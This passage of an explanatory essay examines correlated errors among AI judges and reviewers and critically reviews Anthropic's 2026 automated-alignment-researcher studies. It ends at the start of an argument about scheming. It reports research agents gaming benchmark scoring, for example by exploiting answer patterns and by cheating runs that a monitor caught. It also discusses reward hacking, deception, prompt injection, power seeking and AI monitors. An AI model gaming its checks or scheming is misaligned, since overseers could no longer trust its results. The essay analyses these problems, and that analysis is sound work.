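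After that, the budget should go to the points where the pipeline selects results. Checking all 11 finalists in DREAMS takes fewer reference runs than a useful random sample and covers every material that a laboratory might try to make. Close decisions should also get priority, because a reference calculation is most likely to change a decision when the margin is smaller than the surrogate's typical error. The rest of the budget can go to random checks, including some on rejected candidates.

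Claude Code had access to the cited papers but did not use it, which suggests that a pipeline should require its most important checks instead of leaving them to the agent. These checks also have to run before the step that depends on them, as the new check in the corrected NMR script does.

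## Why agreement between checkers can mislead

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the errors in a set of papers. If their misses are independent, only 1% of the errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 10% still get past both, and the second review only gives readers unwarranted confidence in the papers.

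Two checkers fail independently when knowing that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has. Two good reviewers agree on most papers because both are right, so a high rate of agreement does not show whether their failures are independent. Correlation measures how closely their failures are related, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. If each reviewer misses 10% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, 5.5% of errors get past both, so the second reviewer catches slightly less than half of what the first missed.

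Checkers can have correlated errors without ever communicating, because they may have learned from the same textbook or find the same cases hard.

### How many checks a panel is worth

If *n* checks are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent checks. The formula comes from averaging measurements. Averaging *n* independent measurements divides the variance of the error by *n*. When the errors are correlated, the part they share does not cancel, and the variance falls by only the smaller factor above.

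Ten checks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent checks. Adding more checks with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/*r*, which is 2 here. Ten checks with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 5.3. The formula is only a rough guide to majority votes because it treats the checkers as interchangeable.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Suppose ten studies test whether an AI model is safe. A safe model passes every study, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each. Before the studies, the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes leave a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe.

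Now suppose all ten studies rest on the same assumption, such as that models behave the same way in tests as in use. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and if it is, every model passes. An unsafe model then passes all ten studies with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 10%. The chance that a model with ten passes is unsafe becomes 0.101/1.101, or about 9%.

Another hundred studies of the same kind would still leave it at 9%. Testing the assumption until the doubt about it fell from 10% to 1% would lower that figure to about 1%. An overall safety assessment, which combines all the available research on a model, therefore depends heavily on what the studies have in common.

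Unanimous results can even count against a conclusion. Suppose safe models fail each study 10% of the time by chance, and everything else stays the same. Some failures are then normal, so a long run of passes starts to suggest that the tests are broken. The chance that the model is unsafe is 16% after six straight passes, 20% after ten and 32% after twenty. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography, and find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

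### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers have tried to make critical software reliable by having people write several versions of a program separately and comparing the outputs. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. The method's expected reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

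Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

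Each program passed more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. If programs with these individual failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program, which failed fewer than one test in 1,000 overall, failed all of the same 323. Comparing these two programs could not have supplied the right answer on those tests, though it could still have revealed an error if their wrong outputs differed.

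About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees, like an angle of zero, means that they do. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If the second explanation is right, each round of checking makes the remaining errors more alike.

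The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The original paper concludes only that multiple versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs so cheap to write. Versions written by one model may have more in common than the 27 students' versions or Hatton's nine seismic packages from rival companies.

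### Mistakes that language models share

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

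Part of this overlap occurs because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Whatever makes a wrong answer tempting, a vote fails if enough models choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

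Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number of checks to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these items are ambiguous, so the models may have shared a reasonable minority reading. But ambiguity can't fully explain this, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on another task with fixed answers.

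Other panels gave similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth about two on the same kind of task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth 2.6. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, three such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

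Models also tend to share more of their errors as they improve. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for developer and, where known, architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Better models can still share fewer errors in total, because they make fewer errors. If two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they share an error on 12% of all questions. If they are both wrong on only 2% but give the same wrong answer on 90% of those, they share an error on 1.8%. Agreement between the better models is more trustworthy, but less so than you would expect from their accuracy alone.

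Most of these experiments used short questions with a limited set of answers, and many of the models are now old. Reviews of research papers are closer to what an automated pipeline needs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Criticisms by two different AI models matched in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two different people. A second AI reviewer therefore adds fewer new points than a second person, although the overlap is not itself an error, since the models may all have noticed a paper's most serious problem. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found less variety in AI reviews. In its data, a detection tool classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as AI-generated.

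### Whether AI judges favour similar models

A judge model can overrate a similar model just because the two make the same mistakes. If both would give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own developer. In Goel and colleagues' study, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model as right 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

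Researchers disagree about whether judges also prefer their own style. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families score answers from all four, though no judge scored answers it had written itself. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared how different judges scored the same family's answers. Each family got more support from its own judge than from the others, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Without this correction, Qwen's judge had looked heavily biased and Yi's unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. Inconsistency was a larger problem than favouritism, as the judges changed the winner in 55% of comparisons when the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

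Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, think most of the reported self-preference arises because a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and may choose its own wrong one by chance. When they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the judges chose it almost as often. This accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

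Hiding the author's name from judges has had mixed results. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had made a choice. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes a medical test in which judges still ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. Removing names is easy and may help, but it can't stop a judge from accepting a mistake it would have made itself.

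A bias common to all AI reviewers would be harder to notice, because adding reviewers from other developers would not reduce it. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers based on different models all preferred AI-written papers. When people compared 15 pairs on which the AI scores differed most, they preferred the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the AI-written one in 33%. The sample was small and chosen for its large score differences, so it shows that the AI reviewers' preference can be wrong but not how often.

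### When AI systems check AI research

Jeannot argues that these problems are worse when AI systems run the whole research process. In ordinary science, the people who check a result often have different training, equipment and incentives from those who produced it. In a closed AI pipeline, agents based on the same model may propose the hypothesis, design the experiment, analyse the data and review the conclusion. If the hypothesis rests on a wrong assumption, the reviewing agents then share it. If another agent built on the same model repeats the study, Jeannot calls the result "not an independent test but an echo". People could repeat only a small fraction of the studies the agents produce.

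The measurements of shared errors support the first part of this argument. They do not show how often one research agent confirms another's false result, because none of these studies followed an error through a complete pipeline. Jeannot's account also overstates the problem if it implies that a model will accept all of its own mistakes. An agent that reruns code or compares a claim with the logs has information that the paper's writer may have lacked or ignored.

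Jeannot also predicts that flawed results will enter the training data of later models, which would make this worse. Even models from competing developers could share an error if they trained on the same literature.

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is evidence that a small error can take this route. According to *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025), the phrase arose when software scanned two papers from the 1950s and joined words from neighbouring columns. It later appeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, had suspected a scanning error and suggested that an AI model might have spread it.

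Snoswell and colleagues gave language models passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Its most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training. By April 2025, the phrase had appeared in 22 papers, though the tests can't show how many of those cases came from an AI model.

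Another false claim spread faster. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team in Sweden published two fake preprints about an invented eye condition, bixonimania. One preprint included a statement that the entire paper was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that several chatbots were describing the condition as real by April, and that some scientists later cited the preprints. The chatbots may have found the condition by searching the web, so this case is weaker evidence that false results enter through training.

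Both cases involve a name or phrase that anyone can search for. Nobody has yet shown that a wrong measurement or a faulty method entered training data and then led a later model to design worse experiments. Such an effect would be harder to detect because there might be no distinctive phrase.

### Making checks more independent

Human checkers are not independent either. Human programmers made the correlated errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and while Chang's inverted protein structures were accepted, human reviewers objected to correct results that conflicted with them. Scientists in a field often learn the same methods and follow the same fashions. The useful comparison is therefore between how correlated people's errors are and how correlated models' errors are.

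People appear to be more independent checkers than models, based on the available figures. Kohli estimated that ten people drawn at random were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, well below the 0.77 for the three models. But people drawn at random differ more than colleagues who trained together, so the members of a specialist review panel may be less independent than these figures suggest.

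Wide disagreement between people can also be informative. UConn Today's *The Reproducibility Crisis Might Be All in Your … Software* describes a study in which 70 teams analysed the same brain scans to test nine hypotheses. The teams mostly agreed on four but gave very inconsistent answers on the other five. Their disagreement showed that those answers depended on choices such as which software to use and how much to blur the images. Seventy copies of one agent might have made the same choices and agreed on all nine. The study's organisers recommend analysing data in several ways and asking someone outside the project to analyse it too.

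A team can build similar differences into an automated pipeline. The simplest way is to use models from several developers, but the benefit varies. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between families, and the full panel beat every individual judge. In Kohli's study, the figures were 0.44 and 0.39, and the most correlated pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

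Measuring how models differ works better than relying on company names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a compression program to estimate how differently 38 models write, based on how well it could exploit patterns common to their texts. Shared errors, corrected for chance, were 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Li and colleagues replaced at most two strong but redundant judges in small panels with judges that ranked lower individually. This made the panels more diverse and slightly more accurate, but choosing the replacements required test questions with known answers.

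Reducing the correlation between judges helps more than adding judges. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation in the nine-model panel would make it equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, up from 2.2. Tripling the number of judges at the old correlation would raise that figure only to 2.4.

Instead of taking a majority vote, which discards a correct minority view, a team can investigate every objection. In Litvak's test with planted errors, the AI reviewers together found many that the best single reviewer missed. This approach works when someone can check each objection, for instance by rerunning the code. It takes more time because the reviewers' false alarms add up too, and it can't help with an error that no reviewer notices.

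Checks that use different methods and data are likely to share fewer assumptions than several models reading the same paper. One agent could rewrite the analysis without seeing the original code, while another tests the conclusion on newly collected data. Jeannot considers contact with physical reality the final check on any chain of AI systems. For example, A-Lab's failed syntheses exposed errors in the stability calculations that more calculations of the same kind would have repeated.

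## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Alignment researchers seldom get as clear an answer as a chemist who tries to make a predicted compound and sees whether it forms. They want to know how AI systems more capable than today's will behave once people depend on them. They can't observe that in advance, so they experiment on stand-ins. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents ran such experiments.

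### What the stand-ins leave out

Researchers often experiment on small models in place of large ones. Changing the behaviour of a model with two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can take half an hour on one graphics processor, so researchers can try hundreds of methods. But a small model can't show behaviour it isn't capable of, such as following a plan over several days. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people. Misbehaviour in these models is often easy to catch because the models write out their plans.

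Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used as a proxy for a model's behaviour in deployment. The MASK benchmark, for example, measures deception by eliciting a model's beliefs and then checking whether the model contradicts them under pressure. Benchmarks leave out situations their designers didn't think of, and usually anything that takes days to unfold. They also give little information about rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 200 conversations has only a 2% chance of showing it.

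AI judges grade text when there is too much for people to read. A judge may make the same mistakes as the model it grades, and even an independent judge looks mainly for the behaviour described in its instructions.

Researchers who study the inside of a model also work with simplified replicas of it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which does further calculations on each word and is hard to interpret. A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute for the MLPs that splits their calculations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people can examine them individually.

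When transcoders fully replaced the MLPs, the replica's top prediction for the next word matched the original model's on only about 50% of prompts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers studying a particular prompt usually avoid this mismatch by running the original model, copying its attention patterns into the replica, and adding a correction at each layer. The replica then reproduces the original exactly, but only because the corrections make up for whatever the transcoders miss, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Explaining the model's reasoning through the features alone leaves out everything in those corrections.

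*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates how well a replica matches each layer from how well it matches the whole model. The two can differ because each layer works on the output of the layers before it, like the steps of a learned simulator. Some replicas do much better than 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replica of a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original 98.7% of the time, though only on a few narrow sets of 50 prompts. Researchers can always check a replica against the original model, but they have no such reference for a benchmark meant to predict how a future system will behave.

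*Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic about these measures. It argues that progress is already measurable in many areas of alignment research, and that in others researchers could write a grading guide, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard to game. Both Anthropic studies used problems from the areas where progress is already measurable.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

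People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, using feedback that is sometimes wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the place of people and trains a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls such agents automated alignment researchers (AARs).

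The main task was to predict which of two chat replies is better. A strong student model with 4 billion parameters was trained on labels from a weak teacher model with 0.5 billion. Many of these labels were wrong, and the student had no access to the correct ones. A student that only imitates its teacher also learns the teacher's mistakes, so a good method has to use the student's existing knowledge to overcome them.

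The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as a student trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 75% then has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75.

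Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, these scores would be accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Each had its own workspace, but they shared code and findings through a forum. They started from different, deliberately vague suggestions. When the researchers left these out, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

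Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One was to train the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them. This alone reached a PGR of 0.68. Another was to reward the student for giving the same verdict when the two replies swapped places, which requires no labels. Combined with other techniques, this reached 0.93.

The agents had advantages over the people that the scores don't reflect. Two people working eight hours a day would have put in 112 hours that week, about a seventh of the agents' time. The people also tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The result is better evidence that agents can search this space cheaply than that they are better researchers.

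The score of 0.97 is also probably too high. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that calculated the PGR on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. Agents also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not predicted, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

One of these shortcuts shows the limits of a held-out test. On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. It told the student to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher that the student was supposed to learn from. This method scored well. For maths and code, the researchers had a second test set with harder problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on that too. The harder problems shared the pattern, so someone had to look at the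 method itself to find the flaw.

### Whether the ideas worked elsewhere

A better test is to apply ideas developed on chat data to maths and code without changing the method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports this test for two ideas, with only the numerical settings changed. The agents' best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was about half the chat score, but still twice the human baseline. The other idea reached 0.75 on maths and made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much less reliable for code than for maths.

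The researchers also tried an idea at production scale, using Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's training system and a different set of chat preferences. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The idea is to correct the teacher's labels. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, and where the teacher looks unreliable, it gives more weight to the strong model's own preference between the two replies. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they had the model answer with a single letter, A or B, and didn't try letting it reason first. But they also see the result as a sign that agents tend to come up with ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

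If the measurement was the problem, the same idea should work once the model can reason before choosing. If the idea depended on a peculiarity of the small models, it would still fail with a better measurement. A single trial of one idea can't distinguish between these explanations, so the result doesn't show that such ideas fail at scale, and it provides no evidence that they succeed.

Anthropic's announcement describes the method it tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' "most effective", so readers could easily think that the best idea had failed. The technical post calls the method only one of the top-performing ideas and gives its PGR as 0.78, well below the best score of 0.97. If the technical post is right, the best idea has not had a production trial. The slip is small, but nobody could detect it from the announcement alone, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment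 task* repeats it.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Anthropic published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. The agents worked on small public models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks and calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that each method closed. A method that raises a model's score from 50% to 80% closes 60% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, although the ordinary average is 53%. This makes it harder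 for an agent to succeed by exploiting a single benchmark.

For each of the ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper without results. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agents never saw the test questions. This design included several of the checks that could have caught the faults in earlier AI research systems.

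The table lists the winning method's score for each failure, as reported in the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
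| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
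| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that each of these scores is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones and is therefore biased upwards, as in any search. The size of the bias depends on the noise. An average benchmark had about 200 questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the untrained model scored 50%, the gap is only 50 points wide, and the standard error is 6 percentage points of gap closed. Noise of this size can't explain a score of 82%, but it could account for a noticeable part of the 26% for sycophancy.

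An AI monitor later flagged 2.4% of the runs for cheating. The researchers excluded those runs, none of which had produced a method that the study reports.

### How far the improvements carried over

Each failure also had a benchmark held out from the agents' search. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Some held-out benchmarks differed more than others from those used in the search. For prompt injection, the researchers moved from ordinary text to a setting where the model uses tools. For power seeking, they used new games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised for.

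They also chose each held-out benchmark to test the same underlying behaviour as the others. The deception benchmarks, for example, are all about models that lie under pressure, so a good result on the held-out one doesn't show that the method would help with a model that lies because someone has told it to.

For a more open-ended test, the researchers used Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents a scenario and talks to the model being tested, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The agents' methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because the researchers did not use the audits to choose the methods. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so misbehaviour that it tends to overlook could be missing from both the scenarios and the ratings.

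The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The largest had 14 billion parameters, and the longest conversations in the audits had five turns. The results therefore give little information about models that work by themselves for days.

In the full web report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents optimised a single prompt injection benchmark, and the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two similar benchmarks that the agents had not optimised, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the other worse. Someone who saw only the 71% would have had no reason to suspect this. Three other teams each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods hardly changed the average score on the tests that the agents had not optimised. Using several benchmarks reduced the problem here, but it can only help with differences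 that at least one of the benchmarks covers.

The ranking also poorly predicted which of the better methods was best. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers audited methods from four points in the ranking. A lower audit score is safer.

| Position in the ranking | Deception audit score | Prompt injection audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
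| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking produced much safer models than those at the bottom, but methods at the top did little or no better than those in the middle, despite their higher benchmark scores. Differences within the upper half of the ranking may mostly reflect luck and peculiarities of the benchmarks, or real progress may continue too slowly for these audits to detect. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle the question. For deception, the lowest-ranked method had a slightly positive benchmark score but produced a model that was less safe than the untrained one.

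Many of the methods also resembled one another. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents followed the published literature, which is a sensible place to start. But if a popular technique has a side effect that the benchmarks don't measure, searching through 150 versions of it turns up few alternatives.

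### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and people spent up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents made most of their progress by running their ideas, seeing the scores and trying again, which the people could not do. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen a score of zero would probably have changed something. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

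The size of the agents' lead also depends on which figures are compared. Anthropic's announcement reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several searches, while the 20% is an average of six individual ideas, good and bad. When the announcement compares the agents' best method with the best human idea, the agents' score is only about 20% higher.

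Giving agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results. This suggests they don't need help finding methods that raise a given score. The experiment didn't test whether people are better at deciding what to measure, since the researchers had already chosen the benchmarks.

### Training an early Claude Opus 4.8

Most of the study used strong agents to improve much weaker models. In practice, developers would want today's model to help align its successor. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index and had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method.

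In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is the closest the study comes to real practice.

However, the agent was optimising the same Petri score that was used to measure its result, whereas in the main experiments Petri was an independent test. The early Opus 4.8 had no such independent test, so part of its 65% may reflect what this particular auditor and judge reward. The released model's 72% came from training that had to serve many other purposes. Anthropic's announcement describes the new procedure as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment training, but the agent worked on ten failures, which Anthropic acknowledges are narrow compared with the problems that matter in production. The researchers also did not check whether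 the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

### What the capability check could detect

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, for example by refusing every request. The August study therefore rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's score on any of three tests (general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions), and every method it reported met this requirement.

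However, instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. General knowledge scores mostly held up, but mathematics scores fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking and by 5 for the one against social bias.

The methods passed because the rule was lenient. A score from a limited number of questions has a margin of error, and a method failed only if the trained model's whole range lay below the untrained model's. The instruction test had 200 prompts, which gives a margin of about 6 points in either direction at a score of 75%, so a method would fail only if the score dropped by about 12 points or more. Chen, Wen and Kirchner put this threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points. They write in an appendix that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

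Because both models answered the same 200 prompts, the researchers could have used a more sensitive analysis that looked only at the prompts on which the result changed. Suppose training makes a model fail 30 prompts that it used to pass and pass 10 that it used to fail. Its score falls by 10 percentage points, which the check would allow. But if the training had no real effect, each of those 40 changes would be equally likely to be a new failure or a new pass, and the chance of 30 or more new failures would be about 1 in 1,000.

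All ten scores dropped, which is unlikely to have happened by chance alone, even though some of the methods shared an untrained model and therefore a starting score.

A lenient check makes sense while agents are still searching, because a strict one would reject some good methods by chance and a longer test would slow down every trial. It becomes a problem when people treat a pass as evidence that no capability was lost. Anthropic's announcement reports that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The first version of the paper made a similar claim in its abstract, and the revised version changed "preserving" to "largely preserving". The drops were in the appendix all along, but someone who relied on the announcement would have had no reason to look there.

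A search can also exploit a check's tolerance. In another part of the study, agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and the researchers rejected versions that refused too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring version scored 48 but failed this check. The best version that passed scored 22, and its refusal rating was exactly at the limit. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had refused too much. When raising safety scores makes a model less useful, the winner will often be a method that gives up about as much usefulness as the check allows.

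A single loss of 10 points might be acceptable for a safer model, but such losses could become serious if they added up over several generations. For illustration, suppose that a model follows 85% of instructions correctly and that each new generation builds on the last. Each round of alignment training lowers that figure by 8 points, and the check fails a model only if it drops by more than 12.

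| Generation | Instructions followed | Compared with the previous generation | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | – | – |
| 1 | 77% | 8 points lower, passes | 8 points lower, passes |
| 2 | 69% | 8 points lower, passes | 16 points lower, fails |
| 3 | 61% | 8 points lower, passes | 24 points lower, fails |
| 4 | 53% | 8 points lower, passes | 32 points lower, fails |

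If developers compare each generation only with the one before, all four pass, although the last follows barely half of its instructions. The second generation would already fail a comparison with the original. No experiment has followed such a chain, and users would probably complain about such a steep decline in instruction-following long before the fourth generation. A similar decline in something that users rarely notice, such as how readily a model expresses uncertainty, could go undetected for longer.

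Real development would also hide the loss because new models usually improve for other reasons. If those improvements added 8 points per generation, the score would stay at 85%, and even a comparison with the original would miss the loss. Developers would have to compare each new model with a copy that had not received the alignment training, as the August study did, but on a test large enough to detect a small drop. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a drop of 3 points instead of 12 with the same rule would take 16 times as many prompts, or 3,200. That would be too slow for all 1,601 methods, but the researchers would need to run the larger test only on the ten they reported.

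## The argument that undetected errors could make alignment research misleading

Although a larger test can reveal a gradual loss of instruction-following, no test can yet show directly whether a much more capable AI system would act against people's interests once it had the chance to do serious harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) argues that research agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a dangerous system is safe.

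They examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next, more capable one. At the end of each round, the developers combine all the available research into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new agent is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimated risk is low enough, they deploy the new agent, and it helps study its successor.

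Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which the agents do the work that training has taught them to do, people check it in good faith, and the assessment is still wrong. They set aside deliberate sabotage by assuming that the first agents are not scheming. They also set aside the possibility that the research finds no way of aligning the next agent, in which case the developers would know that they had failed.

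The argument has five premises:

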